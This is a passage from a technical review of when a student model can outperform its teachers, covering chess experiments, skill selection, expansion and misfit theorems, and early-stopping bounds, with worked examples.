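Much of the gain came from a small number of positions. Zhang and colleagues took 100 low-temperature games by the model trained on players rated up to 1000, and compared each move with the moves the model would have made at a temperature of 1. By Stockfish's estimates, the low temperature raised the chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, with a small effect in many positions and more than 5 points in some. Their explanation is that a weak player may play reasonably well until one serious blunder, and a vote removes blunders that different players make in different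 places. The model still matched Stockfish's first choice only 30% of the time, up from 23%.

Zhang and colleagues think the third model failed because its training data lacked diversity. In common positions, players' moves varied less as the rating limit rose. They hypothesize that a player rated 1000 plays like a 1500 player who makes random slips, but that a 1500 player doesn't play like a 2000 player who makes such slips. In an artificial task with five simulated experts, they also found that the student beat the best expert when the experts differed widely and the temperature was low.

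The evidence from the chess data is weaker. There are only three datasets, and the measure of variety leaves out most of the middle of the game, where positions rarely recur. Variety also doesn't show whether the players' errors are independent. The results could instead reflect a limit on how well a small network can play without being given the board position. That would explain why two models with different training data both stopped at a rating of about 1500 and the third didn't exceed it.

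An earlier project called Maia gives some support to this alternative. In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues describe nine networks, each trained to predict the moves of human players at a different rating level from 1100 to 1900. They report that every network plays better than the players it was trained on, and compare each one to a committee whose members' individual mistakes average out. If the networks trained on players rated 1500 and above do outperform those players, a lack of diversity at that level cannot be the whole explanation. However, the announcement gives no ratings for the networks' own play.

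The Maia networks also give an example of a shared mistake. In one position, they predict that players rated below about 1500 will choose a tempting wrong move, so a committee of those players would choose it too.

Chess errors tend to occur in the same positions. In *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) studied more than 25 million moves in positions with at most six pieces, for which computers have worked out the correct result. The difficulty of the position predicted blunders much better than the player's skill or the time available. In many of these positions only one move is a blunder, so everyone who blunders makes the same mistake. Voting still works there if most players avoid that move.

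A vote can only choose an answer that at least one expert sometimes gives. Zhang and colleagues therefore say their results are not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert's ability.

### Specialists who write about what they know

The proof that an exact copy cannot beat the best expert assumes that every expert is equally likely to answer every input. But lawyers write more about law than cryptographers do, so most of the text on law comes from people who know the subject. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls learning from this pattern "skill selection". It uses "skill denoising" to mean removing the independent errors of experts who all answer the same kinds of input. Both explanations assume that the test inputs could have appeared in the training data.

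Skill selection can work without low-temperature sampling. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer each answer 90% of questions correctly in their own field and 30% in the other's. On a test with equal numbers of questions from both fields, each scores 60%. If each wrote half of the training text in each field, a model that exactly reproduces their mix of answers also scores 60%. If each instead wrote 90% of the text in their own field and 10% in the other's, the model scores 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 30% = 84%.

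For two experts *a* and *b*, Abreu and colleagues prove that an exact copy can beat both only if

E[(*r*ₐ(*x*) − *r*_b(*x*))(*g*(*a*|*x*) − *g*(*b*|*x*))] > 0.

Here *r*ₐ(*x*) is expert *a*'s expected reward on input *x*, *g*(*a*|*x*) is the probability that the training answer to *x* comes from expert *a*, and E is the average over test inputs. The condition means that each expert must tend to write more on the inputs where that expert is better. This is necessary but not sufficient. For example, the condition holds when one expert is better at everything and writes most of the text, but mixing in a worse expert's answers can then only lower the score.

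To test these ideas, Abreu and colleagues created roughly 54,500 facts about 25,000 fictional people, places and other things. Simulated experts, each with some correct and some false beliefs, wrote paragraphs about them, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on these paragraphs. The names were invented, so GPT-2 could not have learned the facts in pretraining.

In the denoising experiment, each of 100 experts knew a random 20% of the facts and had its own false beliefs about the rest. The student answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its most probable answer, but only about 20% at a temperature of 1.

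In the selection experiment, each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, mostly within particular topics. When there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about what they knew, the student became almost perfectly accurate. Its accuracy fell as the experts wrote more about other topics. This suggests that a student can avoid a misconception most experts share, because those experts have little influence on it if they rarely write about the subject.

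### Combining facts from different experts

Sometimes no single expert knows the whole answer, but several know parts of it. One expert might know who wrote a film, and another might know which award that writer won. A student that has learned both facts could name the award won by the film's writer, which neither expert could do. Abreu and colleagues call this "skill generalization", and it applies to questions that do not appear in the training data.

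In a simplified account, a student could memorise the answer to every two-step question it has seen, or it could store the single facts and look up one after the other. If it learns the simplest rule that fits its data, it will combine facts once the number of two-step examples exceeds the number of single facts plus a constant for the complexity of combining them.

To test this, they trained a language model with a billion parameters on the single facts and on 80,000 two-step examples, each within one expert's knowledge. It learned almost all the single facts. On two-step questions that needed facts from two experts, it scored 34%, compared with 20% for simple statistical guessing. More varied wording raised the score to 37%. The 80,000 examples outnumbered the 54,500 facts, so the simplified account would predict a much higher score unless facts were very hard to combine.

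The score rose above 60% when the researchers trained the model to name the intermediate answer first, in this case the film's writer. This splits the question into two single facts, each of which some expert knows, and turns the problem into skill selection, which is easier.

### Modelling doctors separately

The students in these experiments were trained without information about which expert had supplied each answer. Guan and colleagues showed that this information can be useful. They trained networks to grade the severity of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, on a five-grade scale from photographs of the retina. The training set had 126,522 photographs, each graded by one or more of 54 doctors. Thirty had graded at least 1,000 photographs each, and the researchers treated the other 24 as a single doctor, making 31 in total.

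A network trained on the doctors' average opinion of each photograph had an error rate of 23.83%. A second network learned to predict each of the 31 doctors' opinions through a separate output, and averaging these predictions lowered the error rate to 21.86%. Giving some doctors more weight than others lowered it to 20.58%, about one-seventh lower than the first network's. Letting the weights vary between photographs brought no further improvement.

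Guan and colleagues argue that a network learns more from predicting each doctor's opinion than from predicting the average, because the individual opinions contain more information. The predictions can then be weighted towards doctors who are more reliable, or whose mistakes differ from those of the others. The researchers learned these weights without any ground truth, by using the models of some doctors to predict other doctors' grades. The weighting would therefore not have corrected a mistake that most of the doctors shared.

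The ground truth for the test photographs was the consensus that three retina specialists reached by discussing their disagreements. The study compares the networks with each other on these photographs, but not with the 31 doctors, so it does not show that a student outperformed its teachers. Two doctors grading the same photograph agreed only 55.4% of the time. When two doctors disagree, at least one is wrong, so the doctors' average error rate was at least 22.3%. That minimum is slightly higher than the best network's error rate of 20.58%, but the figures may come from different photographs, and the best doctor could have been much more accurate than the average.

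## Why would a student not copy its teacher's systematic errors?

A student may not copy its teacher's systematic errors if its inductive bias makes them hard to fit. Sometimes the student cannot repeat the teacher's mistakes without also contradicting the teacher's correct labels on similar inputs. Training it to agree with the teacher then pushes it towards the correct answers. Averaging and voting, by contrast, do not remove systematic errors.

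Two theories describe when a student doesn't copy its teacher's systematic errors. One relies on expansion, which means that wrongly labelled inputs have enough correctly labelled neighbours to outweigh them. The other relies on misfit, the distance between the trained student's predictions and the teacher's.

### An example with paraphrases

Suppose 100 film reviews form ten groups, each containing ten paraphrases of one review. The paraphrases in a group all have the same correct label, favourable or unfavourable. The teacher's labels depend on particular words, so it labels some paraphrases correctly and others wrongly, with 30 errors in total. The student's features depend only on a review's meaning, so it must give all ten paraphrases in a group the same label. It matches the teacher's labels as often as possible by giving each group the teacher's most common label for that group.

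The result depends on where the 30 errors fall.

| Teacher's errors | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three in every group | 70% | 100% | 30% |
| All ten in three groups | 70% | 70% | 0% |
| Six in each of five groups | 70% | 50% | 20% |

If the teacher makes three errors in every group of ten, correct labels outnumber wrong ones seven to three, so the student learns the correct label for each group. If every label in three groups is wrong, the student copies all of those errors. If five groups have six errors each, the student gets all five groups entirely wrong, including 20 examples the teacher got right, and corrects none of the teacher's errors.

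All these errors are systematic, because the teacher would repeat them on the same wording. The student's inductive bias and the teacher's accuracy are the same in each case, so neither can explain the difference on its own. The difference depends on how the errors are distributed among inputs that the student treats alike.

### From co-training to expansion

The theory of expansion grew out of co-training, which Blum and Mitchell introduced in 1998. In co-training, two models learn from different parts, or views, of the same input. Suppose a teacher uses only the headline of a review and a student uses only the body. If the headline gives no information about the body beyond the review's true class, then even errors that the teacher makes consistently on certain headlines are random noise to the student, which can average them out.

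Real headlines and bodies are rarely this independent. In 2004, Balcan, Blum and Yang analysed co-training using a condition called expansion, and in 2020 Wei, Shen, Chen and Ma used a similar condition to analyse self-training, where a model trains on its own pseudolabels. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, adapted these ideas to a student with a separate, weaker teacher.

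Their definition starts with a rule for which inputs are neighbours, such as "one is a paraphrase of the other". Among the inputs of one true class that the teacher has labelled, the good inputs are those it labelled correctly and the bad inputs are those it labelled wrongly. A set of good inputs that makes up more than a share *q* of all the good inputs expands by a factor *c* if the share of bad inputs with a neighbour in the set is at least *c* times the set's share of the good inputs. For example, if *c* is 0.8 and the set contains half the good inputs, at least 40% of the bad inputs must have a neighbour in it.

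The condition has to hold only for sets of good inputs that some available student labels correctly and consistently with their neighbours.

### How expansion corrects pseudolabels

Let α be the teacher's error rate within the class, which must be below one half, and let *D* be the share of the class on which the student disagrees with the teacher. Let ρ be the share of inputs to which the student gives a different label from at least one neighbour. Lang and colleagues prove that the student's error rate is at most

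*D* + α(1 − 3*c*/2) + 2αρ/(1 − 2α).

The proof is easiest to follow for a perfectly consistent student, with ρ = 0.

1. When the student labels a good input correctly, it gives the same label to that input's bad neighbours. They belong to the same true class, so it labels them correctly too.
2. If the student gets a share *g* of the good inputs right, it therefore corrects a share *r* of the bad inputs that is at least *cg*.
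3. The student disagrees with the teacher wherever it corrects a bad input or spoils a good one. With two classes, the spoiled inputs make up *D* − α*r* of the total and the uncorrected ones α − α*r*, so the student's error rate is *D* + α − 2α*r*.
4. The theorem limits how much the student may disagree with the teacher, and this limit ensures that *g* is at least 3/4. Then *r* is at least 3*c*/4, which gives the bound.

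The last step's limit of (1 − α + 3*c*α)/4 applies to the share of inputs on which the student disagrees with the teacher or is inconsistent. The theorem also requires *q* to be below 3(1 − 2α)/4, so that the sets of correct answers are large enough to expand.

Suppose the teacher is wrong on 20% of inputs and a consistent student disagrees with it on 20%. Without further information, the student could be wrong on up to 40%. If *c* is 0.8, the bound lowers this maximum to 16%, so the student must be more accurate than its teacher.

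In the paraphrase example, *c* is 1 when every group contains three errors, because every group of good inputs has a proportionate share of bad neighbours. A tighter version of the bound then gives a student error of zero. In the other two cases, *c* is 0 because the groups without errors have no bad neighbours. Only the elementary bound *D* + α remains, which is 30% for the wholly wrong groups and 50% for the groups with six errors. The students' actual error rates equal these bounds.

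Earlier theorems of this kind required a student to give most inputs the same label as all their neighbours. This is hard for a neural network to meet, since a deliberate search can often find a paraphrase that changes its answer. Lang and colleagues also prove a version for students that are consistent on average. If a student gives different labels to 1% of pairs of neighbours, at most 10% of inputs can disagree with more than a tenth of their neighbours. But this version requires that expansion not depend on a few rare connections between good and bad inputs.

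In the published conference version of their paper, Lang and colleagues add a proof that the expansion condition fails if any available student can match the teacher on every labelled input. Such a student is inconsistent wherever good and bad inputs are neighbours, because it gives them different labels. The good inputs on which it is consistent have no bad neighbours, so their expansion is zero. Expansion therefore depends on both the data and the student. A more flexible class of students may fit the teacher's correct labels better, but it may also contain a perfect copy of the teacher.

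### Inputs that the teacher did not label

Some teachers label only part of the data. For instance, a rule might label a review favourable if it contains "incredible", unfavourable if it contains "horrible", and leave other reviews unlabelled. A student trained on the labelled reviews can often classify the others too. Lang and colleagues call this coverage expansion, and they call the correction of the teacher's wrong labels pseudolabel correction.

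The argument for coverage expansion also uses neighbours. If a consistent student is wrong on an unlabelled input, it is also wrong on that input's good neighbours, which the teacher labels correctly. If it is right, it is also right on the bad neighbours, which the teacher labels incorrectly. Either way, the student must disagree with the teacher on labelled inputs.

Let *e* be the student's error rate on the unlabelled inputs of a class. If these inputs expand by a factor *c* into both the good and the bad inputs, the disagreement *D* is at least *c*(1 − α)*e* + *c*α(1 − *e*). Solving for *e* gives

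*e* ≤ (*D* − *c*α)/(*c*(1 − 2α)).

The full theorem adds a penalty for inconsistency, and its bound cannot fall below *q* because smaller sets of mistakes may not expand. The theorem also requires the student to fit the teacher's labels fairly closely. For a teacher that is wrong on 20% of inputs and a student that disagrees with it on 26%, the formula bounds the student's error at 10% if *c* is 1 and about 15% if *c* is 0.9.

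When *c* is 1, the formula becomes (*D* − α)/(1 − 2α), the same relation between error and disagreement that Angluin and Laird used for random errors. Lang and colleagues show that Blum and Mitchell's original assumptions correspond to this case, with *q* and the inconsistency both zero. Expansion therefore makes it possible to treat systematic errors somewhat like random ones, and *c* measures how good the approximation is.

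### A check on film reviews

Lang and colleagues tested the theory on IMDb film reviews, with the "incredible" and "horrible" rule as the teacher. If a review contained both words, the rule used the more frequent one. The student was a linear classifier that used features from SentenceBERT, a pretrained network that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning.

A student that classified from word counts could have copied the teacher's rule exactly by putting all its weight on the teacher's two words. SentenceBERT's features do not isolate those words as cleanly, and the student built on them could not fit all the teacher's labels.

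To measure expansion, the researchers needed correctly labelled neighbours for mislabelled reviews. They used a paraphrasing model to remove the misleading word, then had GPT-4 rewrite a sentence to include the other word. The results below are for the reviews that the teacher labelled, and the student's are from the worst of five training runs.

| True class | Expansion *c* | Teacher's error | Disagreement | Bound on student's error | Student's error |
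|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfavourable | 0.848 | 11% | 12% | 5% | 4% |
| Favourable | 0.497 | 33% | 29% | 37% | 35% |

The student corrected most of the teacher's errors on unfavourable reviews but did slightly worse than the teacher on favourable ones. The bound was below the teacher's error only for unfavourable reviews. On these figures, the student beats the teacher overall if more than about 22% of the labelled reviews are unfavourable.

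On reviews the teacher left unlabelled, the student's error was 16% for unfavourable reviews and 29% for favourable ones, both well below the 50% expected from guessing. The upper bounds on these errors were 37% and 33%, so the bound for unfavourable reviews was loose.

These results support the theory, but they come from one dataset and one very simple teacher. The values in the table match the tighter formula only if the student is almost never inconsistent between paraphrases. If it were inconsistent on 10% of reviews, the bounds would rise by about 2 points for unfavourable reviews and 6 points for favourable ones.

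The measured values of *c* are also approximate. Finding the set that expands least is computationally intractable, so the researchers trained students on many random samples and took the lowest expansion they found. This could overestimate *c*, because a student they did not train might have had a lower value. They also found only one neighbour for each review, which could make expansion look smaller than it is.

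### Misfit and the closest fit

The misfit theory considers all the predictions that a student could make and asks which are closest to the teacher's. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied tasks with numerical answers, such as predicting how soluble a molecule is. They measured the distance between two sets of predictions by the average squared difference. Under three conditions, they prove that

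student error ≤ teacher error − misfit.

If the teacher's error is 0.30 and the misfit is 0.10, for example, the student's error is at most 0.20.

The first condition is that the student's possible functions form a convex set, so any weighted average of two of them is also in the set. This holds when fine-tuning changes only a final linear layer on top of fixed pretrained features. The second condition is that the set contains the true function, and the third is that training finds the function in the set closest to the teacher's. The teacher can be any function.

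To see why the inequality holds, we write *t*(*x*) for the teacher's prediction on an input *x*, *s*(*x*) for the student's prediction, *y*(*x*) for the truth, and E for the average over inputs.

1. The difference between truth and teacher is the sum of two steps, (*y* − *s*) and (*s* − *t*). Squaring and averaging gives E(*y* − *t*)² = E(*y* − *s*)² + E(*s* − *t*)² + 2E[(*y* − *s*)(*s* − *t*)].
2. Move the student a small fraction λ of the way towards the truth, to *s* + λ(*y* − *s*). Convexity ensures that this is also a possible student.
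3. The original student was already the closest to the teacher, so the move cannot reduce the distance. This means that λ²E(*y* − *s*)² + 2λE[(*y* − *s*)(*s* − *t*)] ≥ 0.
4. Divide by λ and let it shrink to zero. The first term vanishes, which leaves E[(*y* − *s*)(*s* − *t*)] ≥ 0.
5. The last term in step 1 therefore cannot be negative. Dropping it leaves teacher error ≥ student error + misfit.

This is a version of Pythagoras's theorem. The student is the teacher's projection onto the set of possible students, like the foot of a perpendicular dropped from a point to a plane. The truth lies in the plane, so the foot is nearer to it than the point is. If the student can use every linear combination of its features, the lines from the student to the teacher and to the truth form an exact right angle, and the improvement equals the misfit.

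The projection removes the part of the teacher's function that the student cannot represent. Since the student can represent the true function, the projection removes none of it. But if the student can also represent the teacher's function, the closest fit is an exact copy, and the misfit and the improvement are both zero.

### Lower squared error with lower accuracy

The paraphrase example satisfies all three conditions if the student predicts a number for each group, with 1 standing for the correct label and 0 for the wrong one. The number that best fits the teacher's labels in a group is the share of them that are correct, and rounding it gives a label.

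| Teacher's errors | Teacher's squared error | Misfit | Student's squared error | Student's accuracy after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three in every group | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 100% |
| All ten in three groups | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 70% |
| Six in each of five groups | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 50% |

In every case, the student's squared error equals the teacher's minus the misfit. But when the teacher makes six errors in each of five groups, the student has both a lower squared error and a lower accuracy than the teacher. In those groups the student predicts 0.4, which is closer to the correct value of 1 than the teacher's six zeros are, but still rounds to the wrong label. The theorem's guarantee therefore applies to squared error and may not hold for accuracy.

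### How closely gains follow misfit

Charikar and colleagues first tested the inequality on artificial data, where a random neural network defined the correct answers. The teacher's features came from a two-layer network and the student's from an eight-layer network, both pretrained on ten related tasks. Across 100 new tasks, the student's improvement almost exactly equalled its misfit. The same pattern appeared when they added a non-linear function after the final layer, which makes the set of possible students non-convex.

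They then predicted properties of real molecules, using a 12-layer pretrained network as the student and much smaller, briefly pretrained networks as teachers. Improvement again rose with misfit. The same was largely true when they scored school essays and French reviews of public services.

The inequality was less reliable as a numerical limit on the student's error. Charikar and colleagues report results for eight teachers on each of three molecular datasets, and in all 24 cases the student's average error exceeded the limit of the teacher's error minus the misfit. In one case the limit was −0.89, which is impossible for a squared error, and the student's error was 1.39.

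The more general theorem allows for such discrepancies. It adds a term proportional to √ε, where ε is the smallest error the student could achieve with correct labels, and terms that shrink with the fourth root of the number of labels. The added terms can be large. If ε is only 0.01, its square root is 0.1, as large as the whole misfit in the numerical example above. Halving the terms that depend on the number of labels takes 16 times as many labels.

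The difference between teacher error and misfit was still useful for choosing among students. On two of the three datasets, the student with the lowest value also had the lowest actual error. This was not true on the third, although lower values generally went with lower errors. An engineer using this method would need some correct labels to estimate the teacher's error.

### Extensions to classification and non-convex students

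Most classifiers train by minimising cross-entropy instead of squared error. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, prove a similar inequality for it:

student's cross-entropy ≤ teacher's cross-entropy − KL(student, teacher).

Both cross-entropies measure error against the truth. The last term, the misfit, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Its value depends on which distribution comes first. Ordinary training puts the teacher's distribution first, but the theorem requires training that puts the student's first, which heavily penalises the student for giving probability to a label to which the teacher gives almost none.

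Convexity is also a problem for classifiers, because a standard classifier uses an S-shaped curve to turn a weighted sum of features into a probability, and the average of two such curves is generally not a curve of the same kind. Mulgund and Pabbaraju solve this by training *k* classifiers on the same features and using a weighted average of their outputs. The inequality then holds with an extra error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√*k*, so quadrupling the number of classifiers halves this extra error.

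Mulgund and Pabbaraju used 100 classifiers in most of their experiments. On text and images, students with a larger misfit (disagreement with their teacher) had a lower cross-entropy, but the misfit was larger than the improvement. One major reason was that the students could not represent the truth, so even training on correct labels left them with a substantial error. Improvement and misfit matched more closely when the researchers replaced the ground truth with the predictions of the best student trained on correct labels. They also point out that their theorem does not guarantee any gain in accuracy.

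Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, remove the requirements that the set of students be convex and contain the truth. Their inequality averages over the randomness in training both models, and it has an explicit remainder:

student error ≤ teacher error − misfit + remainder.

For squared error, the remainder is twice the typical distance between the student and the truth, multiplied by the typical distance between the student and the average of all the teachers that could have produced it. The remainder limits the harm from the term that convexity made harmless in step 5 of the earlier proof. It is zero if the student matches the average teacher, and Xu and colleagues give an example in which a large enough student matches it.

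The guaranteed improvement comes from variation between teachers, such as variation caused by different training samples. An error that every possible teacher makes is also in their average, so matching that average does not correct it. If training always produces the same teacher, the average is that teacher, and the guarantee reduces to the triangle inequality, which holds for any three functions. With a teacher error of 0.30 and a misfit of 0.10, it would then allow a student error of about 0.75.

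### When disagreement makes a student worse

Disagreement with the teacher is evidence of improvement only if the student's inductive bias suits the task. Charikar and colleagues showed this by swapping their two models, so that the eight-layer network taught the two-layer one. After the swap, the amount of disagreement, or misfit, measured how much accuracy the student had lost, whereas in the original experiment it had measured how much the student gained.

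The same reversal happened when the larger network was the student and the researchers cut its pretraining from ten tasks with 2,000 examples each to five tasks with 250 each. With so little data, the larger network learned worse features than the smaller one, and it lost more accuracy the more it disagreed with its teacher.

A model's generalization gap is the difference between its error on its training labels and its error on new data with correct labels. Li and He (2026) find in *On the Generalization of Knowledge Distillation* that when a teacher's gap is large, a student can have a much smaller one only if its training process diverges substantially from the teacher's. Divergence does not guarantee a smaller gap, and a student with a smaller gap is not necessarily more accurate.

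An experimenter who has measured the misfit still needs correct labels to find out whether the student can represent the truth. Measuring expansion also requires them, to separate the teacher's right answers from its wrong ones. These labels are often missing where people most need a student to correct its teacher.

When fine-tuning changes all of a large network's layers, the functions it can represent do not form a convex set, and training may not find the closest fit. Such a network can often memorise every pseudolabel. The set then includes a function that copies the teacher on the training data, so the expansion condition fails for the full set. The condition can still hold for the smaller set of functions that training reaches, but that set depends on details such as early stopping, and nobody has a practical way to describe it for a large language model.

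## Can size and training procedure alone lift a student above its teacher, and how far?

A student can outperform its teacher by being larger, without any pretraining, if its training stops before it has fully fitted the teacher's outputs. Researchers have proved this for simple networks, where the student's squared error can fall to roughly the square of the teacher's, but not much further. On a scale where always predicting zero has an error of 1, a teacher with an error of 0.1 can produce a student with an error of about 0.01, while a teacher with an error of 0.9 cannot produce one with an error below 0.65.

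### A small teacher and a much wider student

Medvedev and colleagues used a network with one hidden layer for both the teacher and the student. Each hidden unit multiplies the inputs by its own weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the sum. The researchers draw these weights at random and never change them, so each unit is a "random feature" of the input. Training adjusts only how much each unit contributes to the output.

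The teacher has few units, and the student has many more (infinitely many in most of the proofs). The teacher learns from unlimited correct labels, so its only errors come from having too few units to represent the true function exactly. The student starts with its output weights at zero and learns only from the teacher's predictions. Both models draw their units from the same distribution, so the student's features are no better suited to the task than the teacher's.

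Suppose the correct output depends on just one of several hundred inputs. Each random unit responds to a mixture of all the inputs, and a teacher with few units cannot combine those units to isolate the one input that matters. Its best fit therefore depends slightly on many irrelevant inputs. In a very wide student network, the mixtures average out, and the network can respond to each input separately. The student could still copy the teacher's whole function, including the irrelevant parts, but it learns some parts much faster than others.

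### Early stopping as a filter

Any function that the student can learn is a sum of basic components, which depend on the network's design and on how the inputs are distributed. Each component has an eigenvalue λ, which measures how strongly the student's features respond to it. Training time *t* is the number of training steps multiplied by their size. Medvedev and colleagues show that for an infinitely wide student,

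student's component = (1 − e^(−λ*t*)) × teacher's component.

The student soon matches the teacher on components with large eigenvalues, while its components with small eigenvalues stay close to zero for a long time. Early stopping therefore largely filters out the small-eigenvalue components of the teacher's function.

For example, suppose a function can have two components, a main one with eigenvalue 1 and a stray one with eigenvalue 0.01. The true function is (1, 0), so it has no stray component. The teacher has one unit, which responds to the two components in a ratio of three to one. Its best fit to the true function is (0.9, 0.3), with a squared error of 0.1² + 0.3² = 0.10.

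| Training time *t* | Student's main component | Student's stray component | Student's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.569 | 0.003 | 0.186 |
| 5 | 0.894 | 0.015 | 0.011 |
| 7.5 | 0.900 | 0.022 | 0.011 |
| 100 | 0.900 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| 500 | 0.900 | 0.298 | 0.099 |
| Unlimited | 0.900 | 0.300 | 0.100 |

At *t* = 5 the student has learned over 99% of the teacher's main component but only 5% of its stray one, and its error is almost nine times smaller than the teacher's. Its error is lowest at about *t* = 7.5. The student is more accurate than its teacher at any stopping time after about 1.4, but with further training it gradually learns the stray component too and ends as an exact copy of the teacher.

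The filter only helps if the student learns the true components quickly. Suppose instead that the truth is (0, 1) and the teacher's best fit is (0.3, 0.9), again with an error of 0.10. At *t* = 5 the student has learned nearly all of the irrelevant component and 5% of the relevant one, so its error is about 1.0. With more training its error falls towards 0.10, but never below it. The student in this model has no special knowledge of the task, but it does have an inductive bias, and it can beat the teacher only if that bias suits the task.

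Medvedev and colleagues turn this into a general bound. Let κ be a guaranteed minimum for the share of the teacher's error that lies in slowly learned components, *L* the teacher's error, λ₁ the smallest eigenvalue among the true components and λ₂ the largest among the slow ones. If the truth has an average square of 1, the student's error after a training time *t* is at most

(1 − (1 − λ₂²*t*²)κ)*L* + e^(−λ₁*t*)/(2 − e^(−λ₁*t*)).

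The last term accounts for the part of the truth that the student has not yet learned, and the term in λ₂ accounts for the teacher's errors that the student has begun to copy. In the example, κ is 0.9 because the stray component contributes 0.09 to the teacher's total error of 0.10. At *t* = 5 the bound is 0.014, not far above the actual error of 0.011.

### How large the gains are in whole networks

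Medvedev and colleagues prove that in linear networks, whose units output a weighted sum of their inputs, the student's error can be as low as *L*², ignoring logarithmic factors and a factor for the number of relevant inputs. The theorem covers tasks in which the irrelevant inputs vary much less than the relevant ones. For networks with the more common ReLU units, which output zero when their weighted sum is negative, they prove an error of about *L*^1.49. This exponent depends on the assumption that the features behave like Gaussian random variables.

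In their simulations, ReLU teachers had 16 to 256 units, the student had 16,384, and the true function was linear in 32 inputs. The best student's error was about 1.18 × *L*^1.85, so the proved exponent is probably too pessimistic. In simulated linear networks, the best student's error was about 1.12 × *L*^2.03. For each teacher, the researchers picked the stopping time with the lowest true error, which an engineer without ground truth could not do.

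Another of their theorems covers the case where the teacher's error stays at a fixed level *L* as the networks grow, instead of shrinking to zero. The student's error is then at most 100*L*², so the theorem guarantees an improvement only if *L* is below 0.01.

Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, derive approximate formulas that split the student's error into bias and variance. The bias is the error of the average student, taken over all the random units the teacher might have drawn. The variance is the error that depends on which units the teacher drew. The bias falls during training and the variance rises, so the best time to stop is partway through training.

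One example is a linear network whose target depends on one input with a variance of 1, and which also receives 1,000 irrelevant inputs with a variance of 0.01 each. By these formulas, a teacher with 100 units has an error of about 0.083, of which 0.007 is bias and 0.076 is variance. A student that stops training at *t* = 5 has an error of about 0.008, almost all of it bias, so it has removed nearly all the variance despite seeing only one teacher's outputs. This fits the finding of Xu and colleagues that a student's guaranteed improvement comes from variation between possible teachers.

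### Why the teacher's error can at best be squared

In the two-component example, the teacher's main component is 0.9 instead of 1, and this shortfall of 0.1 equals the teacher's squared error, *L*. The two are equal whenever the truth has an average square of 1 and the teacher is the best fit that its features allow. The filter can remove everything else in the teacher's function, but it can only shrink components, so the shortfall remains and contributes *L*² to the student's squared error.

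Medvedev and colleagues prove a limit that holds far beyond random features. It has three conditions:

- The truth has an average square of at most 1.
- The teacher could not get closer to the truth by multiplying all its predictions by the same number between 0 and 1.
- The student could not get closer to the teacher by doing the same.

The student's squared error is then at least

(√(1 + 3*L*) − √(1 − *L*))²/4.

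The proof treats each function as a point in space, where the squared distance between two points is the average squared difference between the two functions. The origin is the function that always predicts zero, and the true function is at distance 1 from it.

1. If shrinking the student's predictions cannot bring it closer to the teacher, the student must lie in a ball whose diameter runs from the origin to the teacher.
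2. The floor is lowest when the teacher is the best multiple of its own predictions. Its squared distance from the origin is then 1 − *L*, so the ball has a radius of √(1 − *L*)/2.
3. The distance from the truth to the centre of the ball is √(1 + 3*L*)/2.
4. The student can be no closer to the truth than the nearest point of the ball. That distance is the difference between the lengths in steps 3 and 2, and its square is the limit.

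When *L* is small, the limit is approximately *L*². As *L* grows, the possible improvement shrinks.

| Teacher's squared error | Lowest possible error for a student | Largest share of the teacher's error removed | Lowest possible error for a chain of students |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 99% | 0.00003 |
| 0.1 | 0.009 | 91% | 0.003 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 62% | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.65 | 28% | 0.47 |
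| 0.99 | 0.90 | 10% | 0.81 |

The limit applies regardless of the two models' features, even if the student's come from extensive pretraining and suit the task perfectly. It covers training that starts from zero and stops at any time, penalties that are smallest at zero, and any search for the closest fit within a convex set of functions that includes zero. The limit also applies to Charikar and colleagues' misfit theorem whenever its sets of possible teachers and students include zero.

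### Chains of students, rescaling and pretrained starting points

The last column of the table is for a chain, in which each student becomes the teacher of the next. A later student might not satisfy the third condition with respect to the original teacher, so Medvedev and colleagues prove a weaker floor, (1 − √(1 − *L*))², which is the same for a chain of any length. No student's predictions can have a larger average square than those of its own teacher, so every student in the chain stays within √(1 − *L*) of the origin, while the truth is at a distance of 1.

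A chain of students may stay far above this floor. In the two-component example, a second student that trains on the best first student for the same length of time lowers the error only from 0.0106 to 0.0102. Adding more students cannot bring it below 0.01, because each can only shrink the main component further.

Rescaling a student's predictions can bring its error below the theorem's floor, which a chain cannot do. Suppose an engineer knows that the average square of the correct answers is 1, perhaps because the task uses standardised scores. In the example, the student at *t* = 5 has components of 0.894 and 0.015. If the engineer multiplies its predictions by a constant so that their average square is also 1, the error drops from 0.011 to 0.0003, far below the floor of 0.009. The theorem doesn't apply to the rescaled student, which violates the third condition. Most of this student's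 remaining error was in the overall size of its predictions, and one extra fact about the correct answers was enough to correct it.

The limit still applies to a student that uses pretrained features but learns its output weights from zero, but not to one that starts with pretrained output weights. Training moves the second kind of student from its pretrained starting point towards the teacher. That starting point may already be better than the teacher, as with Medvedev and colleagues' Chinese-speaking student, so the student can exceed its teacher by any amount. In the example, a student that starts at (0.99, 0) has an error of 0.0001 before training begins, and training on the teacher's outputs can only increase it.

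The large language models in Burns and colleagues' experiments started from pretrained weights, so this limit does not apply to them. For the same reason, the models' gains are not evidence that size and early stopping alone can improve a student as much.

### When the student's error reaches the square of its teacher's

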